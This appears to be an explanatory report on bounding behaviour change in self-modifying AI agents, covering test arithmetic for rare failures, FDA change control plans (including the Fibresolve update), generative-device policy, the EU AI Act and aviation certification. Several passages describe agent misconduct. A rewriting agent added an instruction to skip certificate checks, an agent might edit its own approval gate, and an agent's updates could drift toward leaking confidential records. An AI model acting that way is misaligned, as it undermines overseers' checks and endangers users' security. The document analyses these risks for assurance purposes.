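# Provable bounds on how an agent may change, as grounds for allowing it in regulated and high-stakes settings

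## Why a changed agent has to earn approval again

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as calling tools or changing records, to carry out a task. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a harness, which is the software that makes the model an agent (prompts, tools, memory, permissions and control code). A growing number of agents can change themselves in ways that carry over into later tasks, by rewriting their own instructions, adding tools, storing lessons from past work or retraining the model.

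Regulators and cautious institutions approve a system as it was when they examined it. If the agent then rewrites a prompt or gains a tool, the approval rests on evidence about a system that is no longer in use. One proposed remedy is to allow only changes that come with a proof that the agent's behaviour will stay within approved limits, or a stated statistical bound on the chance that it won't. This has some appeal because testing each new version from scratch, the usual alternative, becomes very expensive when the failures that matter are rare.

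### What can change, and why approval covers one version

A modification is any change to an agent's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), harness or permissions, whether made by people or by the agent itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, lists models, prompts, memories, tools and workflows as the parts where current systems make lasting changes. Its example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A reminder to test the current patch affects only that patch, while an instruction added to the standing prompt applies to every later task. An agent that stores notes on past cases and reads them back also modifies itself during ordinary work, without anyone deciding to update it.

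Even small lasting changes can do damage. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and in response the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip the check that a program has reached the right server. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

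A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed modification before it takes effect. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a simple gate that passes an edit only if it improves results on held-out data by a set margin and keeps the model's capacity, roughly the variety of functions it can represent, under a cap. They prove that this gate preserves the conditions for learning, provided that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guarantee concerns prediction error, which is not a direct measure of harm. Wang and colleagues also count the component that selects and approves edits among the things a self-improving agent may change, and a gate cannot be relied on to constrain an agent that can edit it.

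Approval applies to a specific version because nobody can predict the effect of a software change from its size. An engineer who thickens a beam slightly can expect a slightly stronger bridge. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that software lacks this continuity. Its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so one altered line can do more harm than a rewritten module. They also found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, which an assessor would need to say that the new version is "nearly" the old one.

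In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later software change may require a new notification, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) to help makers tell when it does. Regulators have since begun to approve some sets of future changes in advance, when they are described in a change plan, but by default a significant change still requires a new review.

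### Three kinds of refusal

Organisations exclude self-modifying agents for reasons that look alike from outside but need different remedies. One reason is a rule that prohibits these agents regardless of the evidence. Proving a bound on how an agent may change does not lift the prohibition, though it may give the rule-maker a reason to amend it.

Often no rule forbids the agent, but the law requires approval before use, and the authority's procedure only covers products that don't change. A developer could then have excellent evidence and nowhere to submit it. A bound on change might provide a basis for a new approval route, but the authority would still have to decide what form of bound to accept, who checks it and what happens when it fails.

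The remaining kind is an institution's own caution. A hospital or bank may decline to use an agent that the law permits or doesn't address, because the institution would bear the loss and cannot judge the risk. Good evidence can help most directly here, since the people who refuse can also change their minds. But a compliance department may say "the regulator won't allow it" when the regulator has not said so, and a developer who believes this may spend years lobbying the regulator instead of persuading the institution.

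### Proof, testing and the links a proof depends on

A specification is a precise statement of what must hold. Provable assurance is a mathematical argument that the specification holds in every case its assumptions cover. Empirical assurance is confidence drawn from tests, trials or operating experience, which cover only a sample of cases. Either can support a bound on behaviour change, which is a stated limit on how far a modified agent's behaviour can depart from an approved version's behaviour or an approved set of behaviours.

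Take an agent that handles payments, with the specification that no transfer above £10,000 leaves without a human signature. A proof of that property depends on several links, and any of them can give way:

- The specification may miss the point. Two transfers of £6,000 satisfy it.
- The model of the environment may be wrong. The proof might assume that the signature service never reports an approval that no human gave.
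- The proof may contain a mistake.
- The checker, the program that verifies the proof step by step, may have a bug.
- The system actually deployed may differ from the one in the proof, because of a configuration file or a late patch.

Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs, and computer-checked proof has since done so. They considered the mismatch between the formal description and the real world more fundamental, because formal methods do nothing to remove it. They also noted that learning a proof is wrong reveals nothing about the true failure rate, which might be very high or very low. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no problems yet qualified in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the tools had improved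 but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

An assessor can cautiously estimate a system's probability of failure by counting it as failed whenever the proof's assumptions do not hold. If the assessor is 99.9 per cent sure of the assumptions, even a flawless proof gives a failure probability of about one in a thousand. Lowering that figure requires more confidence in the assumptions, which comes mostly from empirical evidence.

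### How much testing a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n trials are clean, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p is the value for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p the left side is close to −np, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

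*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a series of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety staff use it under regulatory guidance for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The formula makes modest claims practical to support, since 300 trials without an adverse event put the rate below one in a hundred. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million such trials, and showing that it is below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without an adverse event, or some 340,000 years.

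The last figure is a real requirement in civil aviation, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini defended the number as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and the system is usually one of many on board.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates how long testing to that standard would take. Its example is a system that must fail with probability no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A tester with one unit should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With ten thousand units running in parallel, the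 expected wait is still 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then ruled out the obvious ways around the problem. One way is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improving trend. They fitted such a trend to data from six experimental programs and calculated that finding the last bug before the trend line reached the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another way is to run several independently written versions and take the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, run once a second, and fail independently, the combined system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failure could be as high as one in a hundred per hour. Knight and Leveson had tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more coinciding errors than independence would predict.

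Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing works, when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time for the same target falls to about 1.3 years. But they warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. Both warnings apply with some force to AI agents, including those that make only one grave decision a day, because their tasks can run for hours and their output often needs an expert to judge. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the first difficulty for ordinary software, and that doubts now centered on whether the test rig and the judge of correctness were trustworthy.

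In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different route. After a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion should put the probability of its surviving a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand. Prior knowledge can improve on this, but nearly all the confidence then has to come from that knowledge rather than from the test. An observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and will test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

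For Butler and Finelli, this left two unappealing options: lower the reliability requirement to something testable, or give up on measuring it. Regulators have done some of each. Littlewood and Strigini reported that British nuclear industry guidelines barred anyone from assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. By the rule of three, demonstrating that level takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, a large but feasible number. The civil avionics standard took the second option. It set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them reliably, and based certification on good development practice instead.

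Others later took the 1993 paper to set a universal limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading, saying that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. When the requirement is beyond that limit, they wrote, a society may deploy the system with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or openly accept a weaker requirement, at least early in the system's life.

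### Why a modification resets the count

This arithmetic holds only if every trial tests the same system, and any modification, even a repair, breaks that condition. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the harm from a bad fix has no upper bound. To be confident that the software is even as reliable as it was just before the last failure, one must be confident that the fix introduced no new fault. The only way they could see to gain that confidence was to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. They cited records from some large systems in which repairs had eventually become as likely to lower reliability as to raise it.

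If a self-modifying agent handles 10,000 cases a day and revises itself every night, no version gets more than 10,000 trials. Nobody can then claim a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000 on test evidence alone, even if the agent has run for years without a failure.

The old version's record should still count for something. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much. If the old system fails on a demand with known probability p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, then with nothing else known, the new system's worst-case expected failure probability is 1 − c(1 − p). This is because, in the worst case, the new system has probability c of being exactly as unreliable as the old one and probability 1 − c of failing on every demand.

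If an old system has a failure rate of one in a million and an assessor is 99 per cent confident that an update is no worse, the worst-case failure rate after the update is just over one in a hundred. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1 per cent of doubt about the update, because the worst case assumes that the update always fails if the assessor is wrong.

This is deliberately pessimistic, and clean runs of the new system lower the figure again. But the old record helps only an assessor who already trusts the change. In one of the paper's worked examples, an assessor with 90 per cent confidence in the update needed 100,000 clean runs to support a failure probability of about 1.1 in 10,000, whereas a standard calculation that ignores the old system needed roughly 40,000. With confidence of 99 per cent or more, 100,000 runs supported a claim that would have taken 175,000 under the standard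 calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) has since extended this family of methods to the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future.

After an update, then, an assessor lacks a reason to set c close to 1, and a bound on behaviour change could provide one. Suppose a gate guarantees that no modification raises the probability of any event by more than ε. A system that failed with probability p before the change fails with probability at most p + ε after it, so the old record still applies once ε is added to the failure probability it supports. For the record to remain useful, ε has to be small compared with p. For example, a bound of 0.001 would allow a one-in-a-million failure to become about a thousand times more likely.

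### A hundred small updates

Even a strict bound on each update can add up to a loose one. Let each update shift the probability of any event by at most 0.001, and write Pₖ(E) for the probability of some event E after k updates. The total shift cannot exceed the sum of the separate shifts:

|P₁₀₀(E) − P₀(E)| ≤ 100 × 0.001 = 0.1

Suppose E is the agent disclosing a confidential record, and the approved version did so once in 10,000 tasks. In the worst case, where every shift goes the same way, the agent could be doing it in one task out of ten after a hundred updates that each passed the gate. If the shifts went up or down at random, the total shift would typically be nearer 0.01. Random drift is an optimistic assumption for an agent that picks its updates in pursuit of one goal, because whatever made the first shift attractive probably makes the next one attractive too.

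A gate that compares each version only with the last therefore gives weak protection. A gate that compares every candidate with a fixed approved version, and allows the same 0.001, keeps the agent within 0.001 of that version however many updates it receives. But changes can eventually use up that allowance. The gate will then block a change that everyone wants, and somebody will have to approve a new reference version. The old version also has to be kept in working order so that candidates can be compared with it.

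Device regulation in the United States does something like this. Makers who assess a change should compare the device with the "original device", which usually means the most recently cleared version, according to National Law Review's *Letter to file or new 510k*. The Digital Medicine Society, a digital health non-profit, advises that a maker must file again once the combined effect of all changes since that clearance crosses the threshold. Each new clearance updates the reference version, but a regulator decides whether to grant it. French railway law, as Littlewood and colleagues describe it, requires a change to leave safety at least equivalent to what existed before. Applied exactly, such a rule would stop losses of safety from accumulating, but any tolerance in measuring equivalence allows small losses to add up.

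Adding up the bounds on individual updates works only if each bound holds for the whole agent as it stands after the previous updates. One update might let an agent read customer files, and another might let it send email. Both look harmless when tested separately against the approved version, but together they let the agent email those files. Pu and colleagues treat as an open problem the general question of when requirements met by single updates still hold once the updates are combined. If a gate relies on statistics, each decision also carries some chance of wrongly accepting an update, so a long series needs a limit on the total chance of error.

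The value of any such guarantee depends on four things. The first is what it bounds, which may be the probability of every event, the rate of one named failure, the set of actions open to the agent, or only its score on a test. The second is the baseline for the bound, which may be the previous version, a fixed approved version or a written specification. The third is what the guarantee assumes about the data, the environment and the deployed code. The fourth is who has the power to accept it, which may be a legislator, a certifying authority or a bank's own risk committee.

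## Medical devices whose changes are approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices before manufacturers make them. Since 2022, federal law has allowed it to authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan, or change plan, which describes how the manufacturer intends to modify the device and how it will check each modification. If a later version matches the description and passes the checks, the manufacturer can release it without seeking FDA approval again. The checks are mostly statistical tests on patient data. They limit how much worse a new version may perform, but they involve no proof about the model inside.

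### From new submissions to change plans

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a significant change made without a plan generally requires a new 510(k) notification. For the highest-risk devices, which need full premarket approval, it generally requires a supplement to the original application. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found a median review time of 151 days for 510(k) notifications. At that pace, a company that retrained its model every quarter would have the next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one. De Novo requests, the route for a new type of device with nothing comparable on sale, took a median of 372 days. Healthcare Dive reported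 that when the FDA issued its guidance on change plans, the AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time.

The FDA introduced the idea of a change plan in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section allows the FDA to approve a plan along with a device, and changes consistent with the plan need no further application. It covers all types of devices, with or without AI.

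The FDA then published guidance for AI devices, as a draft in April 2023 and in final form on 4 December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) pointed out that the final version stayed close to the draft. The most noticeable difference was the title, which now covered all AI rather than machine learning alone. The FDA reissued the document in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), with the same three-part structure. Plans remain voluntary, and a maker can still file a new submission for each change.

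### What goes into a plan

FDA staff explained the three parts in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). In the description of modifications, the maker lists each specific change it intends to make and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states whether people will make the change or the device will update automatically, and whether every device will change or only those at particular sites.

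The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. FDA staff recommended a table linking every planned change to the methods that will check it. The FDA approves the protocol, and the maker then uses it to decide whether each change can be released.

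The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The maker compares each modified version with the device before any of the planned changes, and must also discuss how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. These requirements guard against accumulated losses and harmful combinations over a long series of updates. But the maker writes the assessment before the changes exist, so it can do little more than make a reasoned prediction of how they will interact.

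The FDA added a similar safeguard for 510(k) clearance, in which a company compares its device with an earlier one. If the earlier device has a plan, the company must use the version that existed before any changes under that plan. Otherwise a device could be cleared by matching a version that the FDA had never examined.

A plan cannot cover every change a maker might want. Changes must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep it within its approved indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. They must also maintain or improve safety or effectiveness and be specific enough to verify. FDA staff advised makers to propose only a limited number of changes. Their examples of suitable changes were retraining on new data from the same population, accepting the same kind of signal from a new source, and improving performance for a subgroup already within the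 approved population. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review article, states that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

Automatic updates are still possible in principle. FDA staff said that they add complexity and suggested that makers set clear boundaries on the range of automatic changes. This is the closest the FDA comes to a bound on a self-modifying system. An agent that retrains itself on a defined kind of data, within stated limits, might stay within such boundaries. This would be harder for an agent that invents a new tool when a task seems to need one, because nobody could have described that tool in the plan.

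When a change is ready, the maker checks whether the plan lists it and whether the maker followed the protocol and met its criteria. If both are true, the maker records its analysis and releases the new version. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and in most cases they require a new submission to the FDA.

### Two scenarios from the FDA

The FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical device that shows both outcomes. An imaging system, sold with an imaging drug, analyses pictures in real time and highlights possible cancers. The maker's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag.

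The maker collects new images as the protocol requires and retrains the model. In tests, the retrained model processes images 20 per cent faster, with accuracy statistically equivalent to the baseline. The maker can release this version without telling the FDA first.

Later the maker wants a version for a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan didn't include that change, and it could significantly affect safety, so the maker has to file a new submission no matter how well the software performs in tests. The plan therefore limits the kind of change as well as the measured result, which gives some protection against harms the accuracy tests would miss.

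### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maker, Imvaria, developed and tested version 2 under a change plan. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria.

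The internal change was substantial. Version 1 used one type of neural network, and its only input was the scan. Version 2 adds a second network of a different type, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). It then combines the two networks' results. If the extra patient data are missing, the software falls back on version 1. The maker trained the new network on the same group of patients used for version 1, none of whom appear in the test set.

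The test set consisted of 300 patients from two American centres, 83 of whom had the disease. Imvaria had used the same patients to test version 1, and it ran both versions on all of them. To pass, version 2 had to show sensitivity above 30 per cent and specificity above 80 per cent. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1 with a margin of 10 percentage points. If s₁ and s₂ are the two versions' true sensitivities, the test has to rule out, at the 5 per cent significance level, the possibility that

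s₂ − s₁ ≤ −0.10

The same condition applied to specificity. To estimate the uncertainty, the team drew 3,000 new samples from the 300 patients and recalculated the difference between the versions for each one.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
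| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Over all 300 patients, version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher than version 1's (95 per cent confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1), and its specificity was 1.4 points higher (−0.5 to +3.7). Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. It found 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for version 1, and raised 26 false alarms instead of 29. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them.

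This is decent evidence that the update did no great harm on these patients. But the guarantee is much looser than the result. An update could pass even if it truly missed several more patients in every hundred with the disease, as long as the test could rule out missing ten more. The maker derived this margin from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, so a maker that measured its original device less precisely would have a wider interval, and its later versions would have more room to get worse.

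A 10-point margin would be dangerous if each version were compared only with its predecessor, because four successive losses of 10 points would take sensitivity from 41 per cent to 1 per cent. The fixed floor of 30 per cent prevents this, and comparing every version with version 1 would too. The choice between comparing with the previous version and comparing with the originally authorised one will first matter for version 3, because version 1 is both of these for version 2.

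A non-inferior version can also still have all the original's weaknesses. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases. By the rule of three, 300 patients are far too few to rule out a rare failure.

### What the test inherits from the original approval

The evidence for version 2 depends on the quality of the test set, which the FDA had seriously questioned in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the public summary of its decision on version 1. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so the results might not hold for modern equipment. Diagnostic practice had also changed since doctors made the reference diagnoses.

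The FDA also disagreed with the original study's pass criteria. Imvaria had compared the software's sensitivity with that of five experts, who followed strict guidelines and identified only 13 per cent of cases. It compared specificity with a fixed 80 per cent, although the same experts had reached 96 per cent. The FDA called this statistically unsound, because each comparison used whichever standard was easier to beat. It found a "small probable benefit" with high uncertainty, authorised the software as one input to a discussion among specialists, and required a further study after release.

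Fibresolve is intended only for scans with slices up to 3 mm thick, which excludes 163 of the 300 test patients. Among the other 137, the confidence interval for version 2's specificity ran from 76.0 to 90.4 per cent. The data therefore do not establish with 95 per cent confidence that version 2's specificity exceeds 80 per cent for these scans, and they did not establish this for version 1 either.

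Reusing the test set made the comparison between versions precise, because every patient served as their own control. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledged that this was not independent validation, but argued that it is far more efficient than commissioning a new clinical study for every revision. That seems right for one update. Over many updates, a manufacturer that keeps the versions that do well on the same 300 patients will gradually select for those patients' peculiarities, and the score will become a less reliable measure of how the device performs on other patients.

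The bound in this case is a threshold on measured accuracy, inside a regulator-approved process. It depends on the test patients resembling future ones, the reference diagnoses being right and the maker running the protocol honestly. The FDA authorised the device on these terms, with the specialists' discussion and the later study as extra protection. A developer who offered a mathematical proof about the network would still have to answer the same questions about old scans and uncertain diagnoses.

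### How many plans exist, and what the public can see

Few makers get changes approved in advance. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity. They found the process generally accessible to makers with different levels of experience and concluded that unidentified barriers remained.

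The exact number of devices with plans is uncertain. Almarie and colleagues counted 28 in 2024, or 16.7 per cent of that year's total. A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found that the FDA cleared 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025. Those two figures add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. The studies may have used different definitions or sources. The FDA's database and its summaries also did not match for 9 of the preprint's 34 radiology devices with plans, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancies by hand.

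Public documentation is patchy as well. In the study by Dabek and colleagues, it included a list of modifications for 90 per cent of plans, a protocol for 83 per cent and an impact assessment for 72 per cent. So for about one plan in ten, an outsider could not find out even which changes the FDA had approved. The radiology researchers gave the documentation a mean score of 5 out of 8, with individual scores from 0 to 8. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a drop in performance that would trigger retraining.

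Thin summaries make it harder for a hospital to judge what it is buying, though they don't show that the FDA's reviewers saw too little, because the agency may hold fuller versions of these plans. For example, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe Fibresolve's plan as part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's public summary of that authorisation doesn't mention a plan. Under the 2024 guidance, more should be disclosed, including a summary of planned changes and performance requirements in the public record and a description of each implemented change in the labelling. A cautious hospital would need at least that much to rely on the bound.

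### The first generative device

The FDA has authorised at least one device that uses a large language model to talk to patients, and it came with a change plan. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under instructions set by their clinician. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that the company applied on 29 September 2025 and that the FDA cleared the product as a drug dose calculator on 23 December. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clearing a new device and establishing a change plan as the two purposes of the submission. The FDA confirmed in its clearance letter that changes consistent with the plan would need no new notification.

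UpDoc's design probably helped. According to the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation, while a locked, deterministic algorithm determines the dose. A deterministic algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, so reviewers can check it with conventional methods. Replacing the language model could still affect how well the software understands a patient or explains an instruction, but the high-stakes decision, the dose, would still follow the same rule, which makes the rest of the software easier to modify safely.

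Makers have also begun to use foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, in more conventional products. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the clearance of software that finds lung nodules and other abnormalities, reportedly one of the first chest X-ray products derived from such a model. Neither this product nor UpDoc is a general medical agent that chooses its own actions, let alone one that rewrites itself.

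### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments. The paper shows how the agency is thinking about systems that change often and produce open-ended output. It isn't guidance, even in draft, and the FDA left open whether its existing legal powers would allow the approaches it describes.

According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA proposes to assess risk along two axes. The first is how strongly the software directs a person towards an action, or whether it acts by itself. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, gives the agency's examples. The first axis runs from neutral information, such as a heart-disease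 risk score, through pointed advice and supervised action to full autonomy. Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy carries little risk, but advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries a lot, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is rated less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

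An agent's position on these axes could change during use. A conversation that begins with general information may drift into telling the patient what to do, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations over many turns. It would judge how directive the agent is by the substance of what it says, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. This suggests that it would be useful to limit how far updates can move a self-modifying agent towards more autonomy or into decisions with more serious consequences, because such moves change the risk that the FDA assessed, even if accuracy stays the same.

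MedTech Dive reported that the FDA is considering benchmarks that sample a device's abilities, much as examinations sample a doctor's, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. The agency proposes ten areas, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope and handling doses correctly. One area covers agents specifically and includes noticing when a tool has failed and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action. Testers would examine the finished device as deployed rather than the foundation model alone, so the assessment would include the harness.

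After a modification, the maker would rerun the benchmarks used for the original approval and compare the results. A change plan is one way to arrange this. The method resembles the Fibresolve test but measures a broader set of abilities instead of two accuracy figures. It has the same limitation, because a benchmark can detect a general decline in performance but may miss a rare and dangerous response.

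Foundation models create a further difficulty, because the company that trains the model may change it without consulting the device maker. The device could then behave differently without the change having gone through any check the maker controls. The FDA asked the public about this problem in one of its 26 questions. It also suggested a voluntary "master file", in which a model developer would confidentially give the FDA information about the model's design, training data and known failures, along with commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission but would still have to show that their own product was safe. The FDA acknowledged that model developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for fixed model versions and advance notice of changes, and in 2024 it proposed rerunning a performance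 test every night to catch unannounced changes.

Perhaps the most consequential idea is to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA is considering this, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It would suit products that change often, since a study before approval examines one version and monitoring can follow all of them. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange and argues that it would save companies money while giving the FDA more evidence. The firm has a commercial interest in easier approval, but its point about single versions is sound. The drawback is that monitoring finds a failure only after patients have been exposed to it. That may be acceptable for advice on a rash, but much less so for a stroke treatment that cannot be undone.

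### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes as a way to organise risk but asked the FDA to refine them. It warned that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wanted the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device.

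Groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the FDA to hold device developers accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is stronger when a device changes after purchase. A hospital might test a product carefully before buying it, but it can hardly repeat those tests for every update, and it may not learn that an outside company has altered the underlying model. Device makers can reply that they don't control the foundation model either. Someone at each of these levels would need to take responsibility for a bound on behaviour change, and a voluntary master file doesn't oblige the company that supplies the foundation model to do so.

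### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act (2024) reaches a similar result by defining which changes require a new assessment. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". Broadly, a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with those requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act explicitly states that changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

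When the Act was adopted in 2024, its high-risk requirements were due to apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028.

The European exception refers to continued learning directly, while the FDA treats automatic updates as a more complex case within a general scheme. Under the Act, the provider must also document how the system will remain in compliance as it changes, but the Act sets no statistical margin and requires no mathematical proof. For most medical devices that use AI, a notified body (an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) would be the first to judge that documentation. A developer with a provable bound could include it, and the notified body would have to decide how much weight to give it. Under either system, the developer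 has to describe the permitted changes beforehand, which is easier for a model that retrains on new scans than for an agent that decides for itself what to change.

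## Aircraft, where systems that learn in flight are kept out

Civil aviation is stricter than medicine about AI that changes after approval. A manufacturer may retrain a model, but each new version must go through safety assurance before it flies. A system that keeps learning in the air has no ordinary route to approval in the United States or Europe, because nobody can examine each version before it takes effect. However, a design called run-time assurance can keep a vehicle within a proved safety limit whatever an unproved controller does. The proof covers the equipment around the controller, so the controller itself can change.

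### Learned AI and learning AI

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, divides AI systems by whether they change in service. "Learned" AI is trained on the ground and then stays fixed. "Learning" AI continues to adapt while it operates.

A company could record data from its fleet, retrain every month and install the result, and the FAA would still regard the product as learned AI, provided that each version went through assurance before installation. The FAA acknowledges that this requirement limits how often a company can update, and it wants sufficient but proportionate methods for assuring revisions. Learning AI produces each new version during operation, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself or take place while the system is running. The FAA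 thinks this may need new regulations requiring, for example, active monitoring of performance or recurrent certification.

A language-model agent with fixed weights could count as a learning system under this distinction if it keeps notes from its work and reads them later.

Learned AI is already difficult for the FAA. In conventional development, engineers derive detailed requirements from general ones and can trace each part of the software to the requirement it serves. They can't do this for a neural network, whose weights come from training data. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, since they require a designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that any failures are acceptably mitigated. But the agency lacks an accepted way of showing this for a neural network. The latest standards for airborne collision avoidance nevertheless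 use risk models developed with machine learning, and researchers have proved properties of neural-network versions of such systems.

In 2024 the FAA estimated that internationally harmonised methods for the most safety-critical AI that is fixed after training might be possible in three to five years. It called AI that keeps learning in use a lower priority and expected it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. The agency wants companies to gain experience first in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft and small drones.

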